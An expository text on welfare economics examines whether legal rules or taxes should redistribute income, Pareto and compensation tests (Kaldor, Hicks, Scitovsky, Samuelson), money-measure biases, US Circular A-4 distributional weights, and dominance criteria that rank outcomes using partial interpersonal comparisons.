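A redistributive legal rule discourages work just as much as taxes do, so the effect of taxes on work is no reason to prefer the rule. But this assumes that people respond to both in the same way. If drivers don't notice that damages rise with income, the legal rule takes money from the rich without making them work less. Goldin and Liscow (2026), in *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, list this among the conditions under which an inefficient rule may be better, along with tax evasion and preferences that vary with income. Kaplow and Shavell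 reply that people who misjudge how much a legal rule takes from them could as easily overestimate the amount as underestimate it.

A more damaging objection is that the transfers may never happen. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) reports that the US Department of Transportation, when comparing projects, valued an hour saved at $25 for bus passengers and $63 for air travellers, because air travellers earn more. Suppose a grant could save 1,000 hours at an airport or 2,000 hours on a bus route. The department would value the airport project at $63,000 and the bus project at $50,000. If it chose the airport and the air travellers then paid the bus passengers $55,000, both groups would do better than under the bus project. Without that payment, the bus passengers get nothing, and the Pareto ordering does not rank the two projects.

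Liscow argues that voters think about different kinds of policy separately. Many support help for the poor with transport, food or housing but resist redistribution through taxes, because they regard pre-tax income as belonging to whoever earned it. He estimates that the US tax code redistributes about one ninth as much as it would need to if taxes were the only means of redistribution. That figure depends on a judgement of how much an extra dollar matters to rich and poor, so someone who rejects interpersonal comparisons can't use it. The law professors Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams also challenge the claim that taxes are always the best way to redistribute, in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics* (2015). They argue that the political effort needed to pass any law can stop a legislature from correcting the effects of other rules.

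Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, replies that US taxes and benefits have become markedly more progressive over several decades. He grants that the data can't prove taxes and benefits have adjusted enough, but argues that redistribution through legal rules would be a mistake even if they hadn't. Courts and agencies that are allowed to favour the poor could also favour the rich. When power changes hands, the opposing transfers may cancel out, but the waste from both would remain.

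A Pareto test should count only compensation included in the proposal, such as the bottled water for users of the polluted stream. If the government adopts the efficient accident rule and only hopes to change taxes later, the poor may end up worse off. Workers replaced by a new technology may also end up worse off if they have only a promise of payment.

### Whether equality can count against a Pareto improvement

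The example of Nero's Rome casts doubt on whether efficiency is a sufficient standard, but not on the claim that a Pareto improvement makes things better. Some egalitarians question that claim too. If inequality is bad in itself, there is a reason not to move from (50, 50) to (60, 50), even though nobody loses.

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the standard reply the *levelling-down objection*. Suppose half the population is blind, and the only way to make everyone equal is to blind the other half. Nobody would gain, and many would lose a great deal. Anyone who values equality for its own sake apparently has to admit that the result would be better in at least one respect, which many people find absurd.

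Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, accepts that blinding people would be better in one respect but far worse overall, so nobody should do it. He thinks the objection persuades people because they assume, wrongly in his view, that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Many people think it is bad in one respect for the wicked to live better than the good, even when nobody would do better under another arrangement. The assumption also has trouble with choices that affect who is born. If either Ana or Ben will be born, and Ana would have a good life and Ben a hard one, the outcome in which Ben is born seems worse, although it is worse for neither of them.

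An egalitarian can accept Temkin's reply and still follow the Pareto principle every time. Suppose someone scores a division by taking the total and subtracting half the gap between the two people. (60, 40) scores 100 − 10 = 90, and levelling down to (40, 40) lowers the score to 80. An extra unit for the richer person adds 1 to the total and subtracts only 0.5 for the wider gap, so a Pareto improvement always raises the score. If the score subtracted twice the gap instead, (60, 40) would score 60, and levelling down would raise the score to 80. The Pareto principle therefore limits how much weight equality can have, but doesn't exclude it. The score does require comparisons between people, as do other rankings that take account of inequality.

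Temkin's cases cast doubt on the assumption behind the objection, but they don't show that equality can matter when it benefits nobody. Someone can agree about Ana and Ben and still see nothing good in blinding people. People who share that reaction but care about the poor can give extra weight to whoever is worse off, as Teresa did with the two boys' medicine. On that view, levelling down isn't better in any respect.

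### Cohen on the Pareto argument for inequality

The Pareto principle can also appear to justify inequality, as in an argument the philosopher Brian Barry found in the work of John Rawls. People don't deserve their talents, so it seems fair to start from an equal division, say (10, 10). But if person 1 is talented and would produce more if paid more, both people could have more, say (20, 12). Since both gain, it would be perverse to insist on equality.

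G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, pointed out in the 1990s that the pair could also share the larger total equally, at (16, 16). This division also dominates (10, 10), and the Pareto ordering does not rank it against (20, 12). The Pareto principle supports leaving (10, 10) but gives no reason to choose the unequal improvement over the equal one.

The unequal improvement is the only one available if person 1 refuses to work as hard for 16 as for 20. Cohen thought this refusal inconsistent with the argument's first step. If talent is a matter of luck and gives nobody a claim to a larger share, person 1 can't fairly use it to demand one. He compared the demand to a kidnapper's. Paying the ransom may leave both the parents and the kidnapper better off, which is a good reason for the parents to pay, but it doesn't justify the kidnapper's demand.

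The comparison is harsh, because the talented worker only declines extra work, while the kidnapper has taken something that belongs to others. Critics also object that a government could reach (16, 16) only by forcing people into jobs. Cohen answered that people could choose such work freely if they cared about equality, and he allowed them to give some extra weight to their own interests. He also accepted higher pay for unpleasant work, since it makes up for a burden without leaving the worker better off overall.

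An official who can't change person 1's mind can choose only between (10, 10) and (20, 12), and the second is better for both people. Cohen could agree that she should choose it. He would deny that this makes the result just, and the Pareto test doesn't show that the result is just.

### Dividing things so that nobody envies anyone else

To choose among efficient outcomes without comparing people's satisfactions, one can check whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would. The economist Duncan Foley proposed this test in the 1960s. "Envy" here means only that preference, not the envious villager's wish for his neighbours to be poorer.

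When two people divide 100 units, (50, 50) is the only full division without envy. With several goods, more divisions pass. Lena and Omar can divide their ten apples and ten loaves, in whole units, in 121 ways. A division is inefficient if she has a loaf and he has an apple, because both would gain by swapping, and that leaves 21 efficient divisions. Five of these are envy-free:

| Lena's share | Omar's share | Points |
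|---|---|---|
| 10 apples, 2 loaves | 8 loaves | (22, 16) |
| 10 apples, 1 loaf | 9 loaves | (21, 18) |
| 10 apples | 10 loaves | (20, 20) |
| 9 apples | 10 loaves, 1 apple | (18, 21) |
| 8 apples | 10 loaves, 2 apples | (16, 22) |

If Lena took a third loaf, Omar would value his own share at 14 points and hers at 16, so he would envy her. Splitting both goods equally would also be envy-free, but it would give each of them only 15 points, so it isn't efficient.

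The first welfare theorem gives a way to find a division that passes both tests. If everyone has the same amount of money and buys what they like at market prices, nobody envies anyone, because each person could have afforded anyone else's share but chose their own. By the theorem, the division is also efficient. Lena and Omar reached (20, 20) this way, with equal incomes of £10.

To narrow the choice further, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a test called *egalitarian equivalence*. A division passes if there is a single reference bundle that each person likes exactly as much as their own share. Whoever picks the reference bundle influences the outcome. If it has to contain equal numbers of apples and loaves, only (20, 20) passes among the efficient divisions, because both people would be just as happy with 6⅔ of each. If it contains only apples, (24, 12) passes instead, with Lena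 holding all the apples and four loaves, and Omar envies her.

Both tests are harder to apply when people have to work for what they divide. Efficiency may require the surgeon to work longer hours than the porter because her work produces more. If she dislikes long hours more than he does, paying her enough that she doesn't envy his free time may make him envy her job. Suzumura (2006), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, recounts Pazner and Schmeidler's result that such cases may have no efficient, envy-free outcome.

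Equal shares also ignore differences in need. If two people have £10 each, neither envies the other's money, even if one has to spend half of it on a wheelchair. The no-envy test can account for need by asking whether anyone would prefer another person's whole position, including their health. But then it may favour levelling down. In an example adapted from Suzumura, two people live in small flats, and each prefers their own to the other's. Both could move to larger flats that they like better, but one of these has a sea view that both want. Only staying in the small flats avoids envy, although both people would rather move. Suzumura notes that someone who adds up satisfactions and someone who favours the worst-off would both choose the large flats, and calls the ethical appeal of the no-envy test "rather fragile".

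Putting efficiency first rules out the small flats, but it leaves no option that passes both tests. It also makes the choice depend on what else is on offer. Suppose options x and y are both efficient and envy-free, and person 1 prefers x while person 2 prefers y. Someone then proposes z, which both people prefer to y, though person 1 still prefers x and would envy person 2 under z. Now z dominates y, and envy rules out z, so only x is left. Adding z, the option person 2 likes best, has left him with the one he likes least. Suzumura proves that any rule that chooses exactly the efficient, envy-free options whenever there are some must sometimes drop an earlier choice because of a new option that it doesn't choose either.

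## Testing whether winners could compensate losers

The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 helped people who bought bread but hurt landowners. Harrod's use of this example had shown how little economists could recommend without comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Hicks called this "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", although he admitted he would have accepted it himself not long before. He feared that economists would use their scruples as an excuse for avoiding live issues, which he thought "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science".

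### Kaldor's test and Hicks's test

In 1939 Kaldor proposed a way to recommend repealing the Corn Laws without comparing different people's satisfaction. Suppose repeal was worth £10 million to people who bought bread and cost landowners £6 million. The buyers could pay the landowners £6 million and still be £4 million ahead. *Kaldor's test* approves a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his view that whether the landowners should receive anything is a political question, on which an economist "could hardly pronounce an opinion".

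Hicks endorsed the same test that year, though he wanted economists to be more explicit about what compensation would be appropriate. The test that now usually carries his name is different. A change fails *Hicks's test*, as Glick and Lozada state it, if the losers could pay the winners to give it up and still be better off than under the change. The landowners would pay at most £6 million to keep the Corn Laws, and the buyers would want at least £10 million to give up repeal, so repeal passes this test too.

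Economists often call a change that passes Kaldor's test a *potential Pareto improvement*. The name makes the change sound better than it is, because a landowner who receives nothing does not benefit from the fact that someone could have paid him. Sen objected that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since the change is then an ordinary Pareto improvement, and unconvincing if they don't, since the losers have been given no reason to accept it.

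The tests became popular anyway, because they apply where the Pareto test can't. Glick and Lozada point out that a US court can hear a case only if someone claims a real injury, so every judgment leaves a winner and a loser. Scholars who wanted to assess the law by its efficiency therefore needed another test, and most say they follow Kaldor and Hicks.

### When two options each beat the other

Kaldor's test can approve a change and then approve reversing it. Suppose two people share an orchard that can grow either 52 apples or 52 pears. Person 1 gets one point for every ten apples or every six pears. Person 2 gets one point for every six apples or every ten pears. By custom, person 1 takes 40 of the apples when the orchard grows apples, and person 2 takes 40 of the pears when it grows pears.

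| Crop | Customary division | Points | Possible redistribution | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apples | 40 and 12 | (4, 2) | 25 and 27 | (2.5, 4.5) |
| B: pears | 12 and 40 | (2, 4) | 27 and 25 | (4.5, 2.5) |

If the orchard switches from apples to pears, person 1 falls from 4 points to 2. But person 2 could then give 15 pears to person 1, which would put them at (4.5, 2.5), better for both than (4, 2). So the switch passes Kaldor's test. Switching back to apples also passes, because person 1 could then give 15 apples to person 2, which would put them at (2.5, 4.5), better for both than (2, 4).

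Kaldor's test approves both switches. Hicks's test makes the opposite mistake and rejects both, so it always favours whatever the orchard grows now. While the orchard grows apples, person 1 could offer person 2 those 15 apples to leave things alone, and both would prefer that to pears at (2, 4). The same is true in reverse while it grows pears.

The contradiction arises because each crop goes mostly to the person who would rather have the other fruit, so a modest gift of fruit to the other person does a lot of good. Tibor Scitovsky discovered the problem in 1941 using a similar model of two people and two goods, in which a change raises the total quantity of one good and lowers the other. He called the contradiction an "absurd result". It can arise among people with ordinary but different tastes when a change alters what the economy produces, as trade reforms like the repeal of the Corn Laws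 do.

### Stricter versions of the test

Scitovsky proposed that a change should have to pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. Under his *double test*, a new situation is better than the old one only if redistribution in the new situation could make everyone better off than in the old one, and redistribution in the old situation could not make everyone better off than in the new one. In the orchard, neither crop is better than the other by this test, so the contradiction disappears and the pair is unranked again.

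However, the verdict can depend on how the new crop is divided, even though the test was supposed to set distribution aside. Suppose the custom for pears gave 36 to person 1 and only 16 to person 2, for (6, 1.6). The switch from apples would now pass the double test. The pears could still be divided 27 and 25, which both people prefer to (4, 2), and no division of the apples could give person 1 as many as 6 points. The orchard still yields 52 pears and person 2 still loses by the switch, so the verdict has changed only because the pears are divided differently.

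The double test can also go in a circle, as W. M. Gorman proved in 1955. Here are three options, each of which allows just one redistribution:

| Option | Result | Result after redistribution | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 8) | (9, 3) | R |
| Q | (5, 5) | (3, 9) | P |
| R | (8, 2) | (6, 6) | Q |

Q beats P because redistribution under Q can give (3, 9), which is better for both people than P's (2, 8), and neither of the two results available under P is better for both than Q's (5, 5). In the same way, R beats Q and P beats R. A government that applied the double test one step at a time could go from P to Q to R and back to P. The Pareto test leaves all three unranked, because person 1 prefers R to Q and Q to P, and person 2 prefers the reverse.

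Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that Scitovsky should have compared "the totality of all possible positions in each situation". Under *Samuelson's test*, one option is better than another only if, for every way of dividing the second option's goods, some division of the first's would make everyone better off. The test can't produce circular rankings, because if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

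But a test that requires one option to win at every division ranks very few options. If person 1 received the whole crop, he would get 5.2 points from apples and 8.7 from pears, while person 2 would get 8.7 from apples and 5.2 from pears, so neither crop wins at every division. An orchard that grew 60 apples would beat one that grew 52, but most policies produce more of some things and less of others. The test also still compares only the divisions that are possible, so a new variety of tree that yields 60 apples passes even if person 1 takes them all and person 2, who used to have 12, is left with nothing.

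The British economist Ian Little concluded that economists have to make judgements about distribution and should make them openly. In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), he proposed approving a change if it passes Hicks's test and does not make the distribution of wealth worse. The switch from apples at (4, 2) to pears at (6, 1.6), for example, can be split into two steps. Moving three apples from person 2 to person 1 would give (4.3, 1.5), and going from there to the pears is a Pareto improvement. So anyone who sees nothing wrong with moving the three apples should approve the whole switch. Little's test does not settle the question for someone who thinks person 2 already has too little.

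*Little's test* is the most explicit of these criteria about where the value judgement comes in, but Kaldor had hoped to do without one. Someone must compare the two people's claims to decide whether person 1 may have three of person 2's apples, and a person willing to do that could perhaps have compared (4, 2) with (6, 1.6) directly.

### Adding up gains in money

Nobody can list every way of redistributing an economy's goods, so economists estimate gains and losses in money. The usual measure is the *compensating variation*. For a winner, it is the most they could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For a loser, it is the least they would have to receive to be as well off as before, counted as a negative number. If these amounts add up to more than zero, the winners seem to have enough to compensate the losers, so a positive sum seems equivalent to passing Kaldor's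 test.

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that it isn't. Lena, who values an apple at 2 points and a loaf at 1, and Omar, who does the reverse, can illustrate his result. Compare two efficient divisions of their ten apples and ten loaves:

- Lena has ten apples and two loaves, and Omar has eight loaves, for (22, 16). The market price is £2 for an apple and £1 for a loaf.
- Lena has eight apples, and Omar has ten loaves and two apples, for (16, 22). The market price is £1 for an apple and £2 for a loaf.

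Suppose they move to the division that favours Omar. Lena now has apples worth £8. To get back to 22 points at the new prices, she would need eleven apples, which cost £11, so her compensating variation is −£3. Omar has goods worth £22 and would need only £16 to keep his old 16 points, so his is +£6. The sum is +£3. If they move back, Lena's figure is +£6 and Omar's is −£3, so the sum is again +£3.

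| Move | Lena | Omar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the division that favours Omar | −£3 | +£6 | +£3 |
| To the division that favours Lena | +£6 | −£3 | +£3 |

By this measure society gains £3 from the change and another £3 from reversing it, although Omar and Lena have the same apples and loaves between them throughout. Omar also can't compensate Lena and still be better off himself. For £3 to compensate her, she would have to buy three more apples with it, but there are only ten apples in all. He can give her 22 points only by returning the two apples and adding two loaves, which puts him back at 16.

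The surplus appears because the calculation treats prices as fixed. After the first move apples are cheap, so a small sum seems enough to satisfy someone who likes apples. But if people tried to spend their compensation, nobody would have the extra apples to sell.

According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson extended the result in 1990. They showed that the sum of compensating variations is never negative for a move between two efficient positions, and is generally positive when relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. The *Boadway paradox* is therefore the normal case. This measure is even less consistent than Kaldor's test, which both of Lena and Omar's moves fail, because switching from one efficient division of the same goods to another can't make both of them better off.

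The sum can be trusted if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is reasonable for a footbridge, which has little effect on prices, but poor for a reform like the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread.

### Why money measures favour the rich

Even when the arithmetic is sound, adding up gains measured in money gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a city needs an incinerator and can put it in either of two districts, each with 1,000 households. It will save the city £10 million in either place. To put up with the smoke, each household in the rich district would want £4,000, and each household in the poor district would want £500.

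| Site | Saving | Loss to residents | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich district | £10 million | £4 million | £6 million |
| Poor district | £10 million | £0.5 million | £9.5 million |

Either site passes Kaldor's test, and the poor district gives the larger net gain. Poor households may dislike smoke as much as rich ones do, but they would spend £500 on more urgent needs. The US Department of Transportation values air travellers' time above bus passengers', which has the same effect.

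The calculation treats the smoke as hurting the rich eight times as much as the poor. Someone who rejects comparisons between people can't say that, or that it hurts both groups equally. Hicks saw the problem in the work of Marshall and Pigou, who added up money gains without allowing for money's different value to rich and poor, although "on their own principles" they should perhaps have done so.

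The result also depends on which question the analyst asks. A family with £300 in savings might want £5,000 to accept the incinerator, but could offer only £300 to keep it away. The compensating variation uses the higher figure. The *equivalent variation*, which measures what people would pay to avoid a loss or accept in place of a gain, uses the lower one. The two figures would be closer for a family with plenty of savings. So the poor do worst when officials treat a district's quiet and clean air as something its residents have to buy.

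Glick and Lozada go further and argue that every economic definition of efficiency is biased towards the wealthy, so that using it in law in practice defends the powerful. Their paper is openly polemical, and the motives they find in the history of the subject don't settle whether a particular calculation is sound. But the bias does follow from how the measure works, and its size depends on how unequal incomes are among the people affected.

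### The defence from many decisions

The best reply to these objections is that people live through many decisions. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community made every change that passed the test, and no others, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time had passed. People who lost from one change would gain from later ones, and nobody would need to organise payments.

Suppose each decision either gives a person £200 or costs them £100, with even odds and independently of earlier decisions. The average gain is £50 per decision. After one decision, half the population has lost money. About 17 percent are behind overall after ten decisions, about 6 percent after twenty, and fewer than 1 in 2,000 after a hundred. In a city of a million, that still leaves more than 400 people worse off, so the sequence would fail a strict Pareto test. Still, it is hard to think of a rule that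 would be as easy to administer and give better results.

Hicks in effect applies the Pareto test *ex ante* to the rule instead of to each decision. If nobody knows which decisions will hurt them, everyone can expect to gain from adopting the rule, just as homeowners can from insurance. Applying the Pareto test strictly to each decision would block nearly all of the hundred changes and leave everyone £5,000 poorer on average.

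The reply depends on the losses being independent. Suppose half the people have a 75 percent chance of gaining each time, and the other half have only a 25 percent chance. The average gain per decision is still £50, so every decision still passes the test. After a hundred decisions, people in the lucky half have gained £12,500 on average, and people in the unlucky half have lost £2,500. About 97 percent of the unlucky half are behind, and further decisions make them worse off on average.

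The money measure makes this pattern likely, because the reasoning that puts the incinerator in the poor district will also put the bus depot and the sewage works there. After twenty such decisions, each household has borne losses it values at £10,000, though no single decision looks unfair when its figures are considered alone. Hicks's defence is therefore weakest for the people the test already treats worst.

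Independence isn't enough if some losses are very large. A steelworker who loses £200,000 in lifetime earnings when a tariff ends would need 4,000 decisions with an average gain of £50 to make up the loss. Someone who is 80 is unlikely to live long enough for later gains to offset a large loss. The defence works for people who will be around for most of a long series of small, varied decisions, such as where to put bus stops.

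An official who relies on it ought to check whether it holds, by recording which groups lose from each decision and adding up the results every few years. This would not require comparing one group's satisfaction with another's, because it would show only whether each group was ahead or behind by its own valuation.

### Cost-benefit analysis and US guidance

*Cost-benefit analysis* applies the test routinely. An analyst estimates in money what everyone affected by a project would gain or lose, subtracts the losses and the project's cost from the gains, and recommends the project if the result is positive. Suppose a bypass would save drivers time worth £12 million, cost taxpayers £7 million and bring noise that residents would want £3 million to accept. The net gain is £2 million, so the project passes the test, though the residents are not paid the £3 million. *The New Palgrave Dictionary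 of Economics and the Law* calls all the compensation criteria "fundamentally disappointing" in theory. An applied economist has to hope that relative prices won't change much and "make a leap of faith".

In the United States, federal agencies follow instructions called *Circular A-4* when they analyse proposed regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees this work for the president, issued the circular in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. Under the 2003 version, a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. The 2023 version let agencies apply *distributional weights*, which count a dollar for more if it goes to someone poor. The formula was

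weight = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^(−1.4).

If the national median income is $75,000, a dollar to households earning $25,000 counts as about $4.70, and a dollar to households earning $200,000 counts as about 25 cents. Suppose a regulation would benefit the poorer group by $30 million and cost the richer group $100 million. Without weights, it fails, because its costs exceed its benefits by $70 million. With weights, it passes easily, because the benefits count as about $140 million and the costs as about $25 million.

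The circular did not apply the weights to reductions in the risk of death. Agencies already use a single figure, around $12 million, for each death a regulation is expected to prevent, whether the people at risk are rich or poor. This single figure is a large exception to the rule that benefits are worth whatever people would pay for them, since the rich would generally pay more for safety.

Supporters of weights argue that dollars measure welfare poorly if a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that suitable weights would make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare at any income. This requires the kind of interpersonal comparison that Robbins called unscientific. The exponent of 1.4 is an assumption about how quickly the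 value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and a different exponent could change whether a regulation's weighted benefits exceed its costs.

Cordes, one of the circular's eight official peer reviewers, opposed this use of weights. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), he argues that a weighted total combines efficiency and fairness in one number, so readers can't tell which produced the result. He also doubts, as Robbins did, that a rule about how one person values extra money applies across people. He would rather show the unweighted total, describe separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. The final version partly accommodated him by telling agencies to present unweighted results as their primary estimates.

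His proposal would also be the most useful to someone applying a Pareto test, because it identifies the losers, whereas a total hides them with or without weights. It would take a good deal of work, because the people who pay first may not be the ones who end up losing. A rule that makes factories cut their carbon emissions imposes a cost on the factories first, but they may pass it on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices.

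The weights didn't last long. The 2023 circular applied to newly proposed regulations from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered the office on 31 January to rescind it and reinstate the 2003 version, in the Federal Register's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Cordes, writing in February 2026, confirms that the 2003 circular was again the guiding document.

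The same order reinstated a 2018 agreement on White House review of tax regulations, where ignoring distribution is a particular problem. If a regulation moves $1 million from one group to another, the gain and loss cancel out in an unweighted analysis. Only the cost of administering the transfer remains, so the regulation always seems to do harm. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that such an analysis leaves out what the regulation is meant to achieve. They would still have analysts estimate the cost of compliance, so that policymakers can judge whether the transfer is worth that cost.

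## Ranking more options with limited comparisons between people

The Pareto test makes no comparisons between people, whereas an analyst who uses distributional weights puts an exact figure on how much more a dollar matters to one person than to another. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had concentrated on these two extremes, although people often make judgements that need only partial comparisons. For example, we can be sure that a woman with a broken leg is worse off than her healthy neighbour without knowing by how much. A decision-maker who accepts even a few such comparisons can rank pairs of options that the Pareto test leaves unranked.

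### Sorting people from worst off to best off

Suppose a change moves two people from (1, 4) to (5, 2). Person 1 gains and person 2 loses, so the Pareto test doesn't rank the two outcomes. The *Suppes-Sen criterion* first sorts each outcome from worst off to best off, which gives (1, 4) and (2, 5). The worst-off person now has 2 instead of 1, and the best-off person has 5 instead of 4, so the criterion ranks (5, 2) above (1, 4).

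If it doesn't matter who is in which position, (1, 4) is exactly as good as (4, 1), and (5, 2) dominates (4, 1). The criterion therefore adds impartiality and comparisons of levels to the Pareto test. Applying it requires judging that person 1 with 5 is better off than person 2 with 4, but not whether person 1's gain is larger than person 2's loss.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed the criterion in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966) as a definition of when one outcome is "more just than" another. In one of his examples, person 1 can travel to Hawaii or New York, and person 2 to Florida or Chicago. An arbitrator who knows both people ranks the trips, from best to worst, as Hawaii, Florida, New York, Chicago. The criterion can't rank Hawaii and Chicago against New York and Florida, because the first pair includes both the best trip and the worst. If the arbitrator thought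 Chicago better than New York, Hawaii and Chicago would rank higher, since Hawaii is better than Florida and Chicago would be better than New York.

In a large group, the Suppes-Sen criterion ranks many more pairs of options than the Pareto test does. Suppose each person's wellbeing under each of two options is an independent draw from the same distribution. For *n* people, the chance that the Pareto test ranks the options is 2^(1−*n*), as before. The chance that the Suppes-Sen criterion ranks them is 2/(*n* + 1), by a standard result about counting ballots.

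| People | Pareto test | Suppes-Sen criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 9.5% |

Suppes still considered the criterion weak. He described a choice in which two people can get the third- and fourth-best of seven positions, or one can get the best and the other the worst. He thought the more equal outcome fairer, but the criterion doesn't rank the two outcomes.

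### Comparing running totals

*Generalized Lorenz dominance* ranks some pairs of this kind. It sorts people in the same way but then compares running totals, starting with the worst off. One outcome ranks above another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

The Suppes-Sen criterion doesn't rank (5, 2) against (4, 4), because the worst-off person does better under (4, 4) but the best-off person does worse. Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks (4, 4) higher, because its running totals, starting from the worst-off person, are 4 and 8, compared with 2 and 7 for (5, 2).

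We can get from (5, 2) to (4, 4) by moving one point from person 1 to person 2, which gives (4, 3), and then giving person 2 an extra point. Anyone who thinks that the transfer doesn't make things worse and that the extra point makes them better should rank (4, 4) above (5, 2). But this argument requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses as well as levels, since the point person 1 loses has to equal the point person 2 gains. *Generalized Lorenz dominance orders* (Egghe and Rousseau 2022) proves general theorems about transfers and increases of this kind.

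In practice, analysts usually apply the test to incomes. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training guide for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, start with five people and change their incomes in several ways:

| Incomes | Running totals | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 3, 9, 18, 30, 45 | |
| 3, 6, 11, 12, 15 | 3, 9, 20, 32, 47 | better |
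| 3, 6, 9, 12, 13 | 3, 9, 18, 30, 43 | worse |
| 4, 6, 8, 11, 16 | 4, 10, 18, 29, 45 | unranked |

In the second row, the middle earner gains 2 and nobody loses. An ordinary Lorenz curve, which shows shares of total income, would leave this Pareto improvement unranked, because the share of the two poorest people falls from 20 to 19.1 percent. It would also favour the third row, where the richest person loses 2 and nobody gains. Generalized Lorenz dominance avoids both results because it uses amounts instead of shares. In the last row, one unit moves from the third person to the poorest and another from the fourth person to the richest, and the test can't determine whether the first transfer makes up for the second.

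The economist Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that if one distribution dominates another in this way, everyone who favours higher incomes and dislikes inequality, however strongly, should prefer the dominant one.

These tests can also compare countries, which the Pareto test can't do because different people live in each. Bishop, Formby and Thistle (1991), in *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions*, applied both tests to two international data sets. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that comparing sorted incomes ranked 75 to 78 percent of country pairs, and comparing running totals ranked 82 to 84 percent. Both tests ranked a far higher share of pairs than they would for random outcomes, probably because incomes at every rank tend to be higher in a rich country than in a poor one.

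Bishop and colleagues concluded that much of the running totals' power to rank distributions came from a preference for higher incomes, not for equality. The last running total is the sum of everyone's income, so a more equal distribution can't rank higher if its total is even slightly lower. For example, (10, 10) doesn't rank above (20, 1), because its total is 20 and the other's is 21.

### Knowing only a range of exchange rates

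A decision-maker can also compare gains and losses without knowing who is better off. Suppose a change gives person 1 a gain of 10 and person 2 a loss of 3, each in that person's own units. To compare them, the decision-maker needs to know how many of person 1's units are worth one of person 2's. If this exchange rate could be any positive number, the decision-maker can rank only the pairs of options that the Pareto test already ranks.

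Now suppose we know that the rate lies somewhere between one half and two. Person 2's loss of 3 is then worth between 1.5 and 6 of person 1's units, so the gain of 10 outweighs it at every possible rate. A loss of 7 would be worth between 3.5 and 14, so that change stays unranked. Sen called this kind of limited knowledge *partial comparability*. The narrower the range, the more it can settle:

| Possible exchange rates | Losses that a gain of 10 outweighs |
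|---|---|
| anything above 0 | none |
| 1/10 to 10 | less than 1 |
| 1/2 to 2 | less than 5 |
| 4/5 to 5/4 | less than 8 |
| exactly 1 | less than 10 |

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's model as a weighted sum of utilities with unknown weights that lie within limits. One option ranks above another if it has the higher sum under all the possible weights. The ranking is transitive because the ranking under each set of weights is transitive. Suppose one person gains and another loses, and the gain and the loss are each equally likely to be any size up to 10. If the ratio of the two people's weights can be anywhere from one half to two, the method settles half of these conflicts. Unlike a near-unanimity rule, this method depends on how much people gain or lose, not only on how many are on each side.

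When many people lose, even a very wide range of possible weights on different people's utilities may be enough to rank two options. Sen returned to Nero and the burning of Rome in his Nobel lecture. He thought we could easily accept that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match everyone's utilities exactly. Suppose Nero gained 1,000 units from the fire and 100,000 other Romans lost 10 each. His gain would equal their total loss of a million only if one of his units were worth a thousand of theirs. So someone who is sure only that no person's unit is worth more than a hundred of anyone else's can still conclude that the fire did more harm than good. Doubting this requires taking seriously Jevons's suggestion that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another.

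The same method can settle some choices even when people disagree about distributional weights. The regulation that would benefit poorer households by $30 million and cost richer ones $100 million passes with any exponent above about 0.58, including the US government's 1.4. Two analysts can therefore both approve it even if one thinks the right exponent is 1 and the other thinks it is 2.

But comparing gains and losses doesn't protect people who are badly off. Suppose levels are comparable too, and a change takes two people from (10, 4) to (20, 1). Person 1's gain of 10 outweighs person 2's loss of 3, so the change passes with a range of one half to two, although the worse-off person loses most of what she had. Generalized Lorenz dominance leaves this pair unranked, so the extra pairs a decision-maker can rank depend on the kind of comparison as well as its precision. Sen makes the related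 objection that maximising total utility gives a smaller share of income to someone who, because of a disability, gets less enjoyment from it than others do.

### Ranking every pair

A *Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function*, named after the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, leaves no gaps. It gives every outcome a score that depends on how well off each person is:

W = F(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ).

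Economists usually require the score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses, so that it agrees with the Pareto test. The user can choose almost any formula that meets this requirement. The table applies three formulas to the options (4, 4), (6, 5) and (9, 3).

| Formula | (4, 4) | (6, 5) | (9, 3) | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 11 | 12 | (9, 3), (6, 5), (4, 4) |
| Product | 16 | 30 | 27 | (6, 5), (9, 3), (4, 4) |
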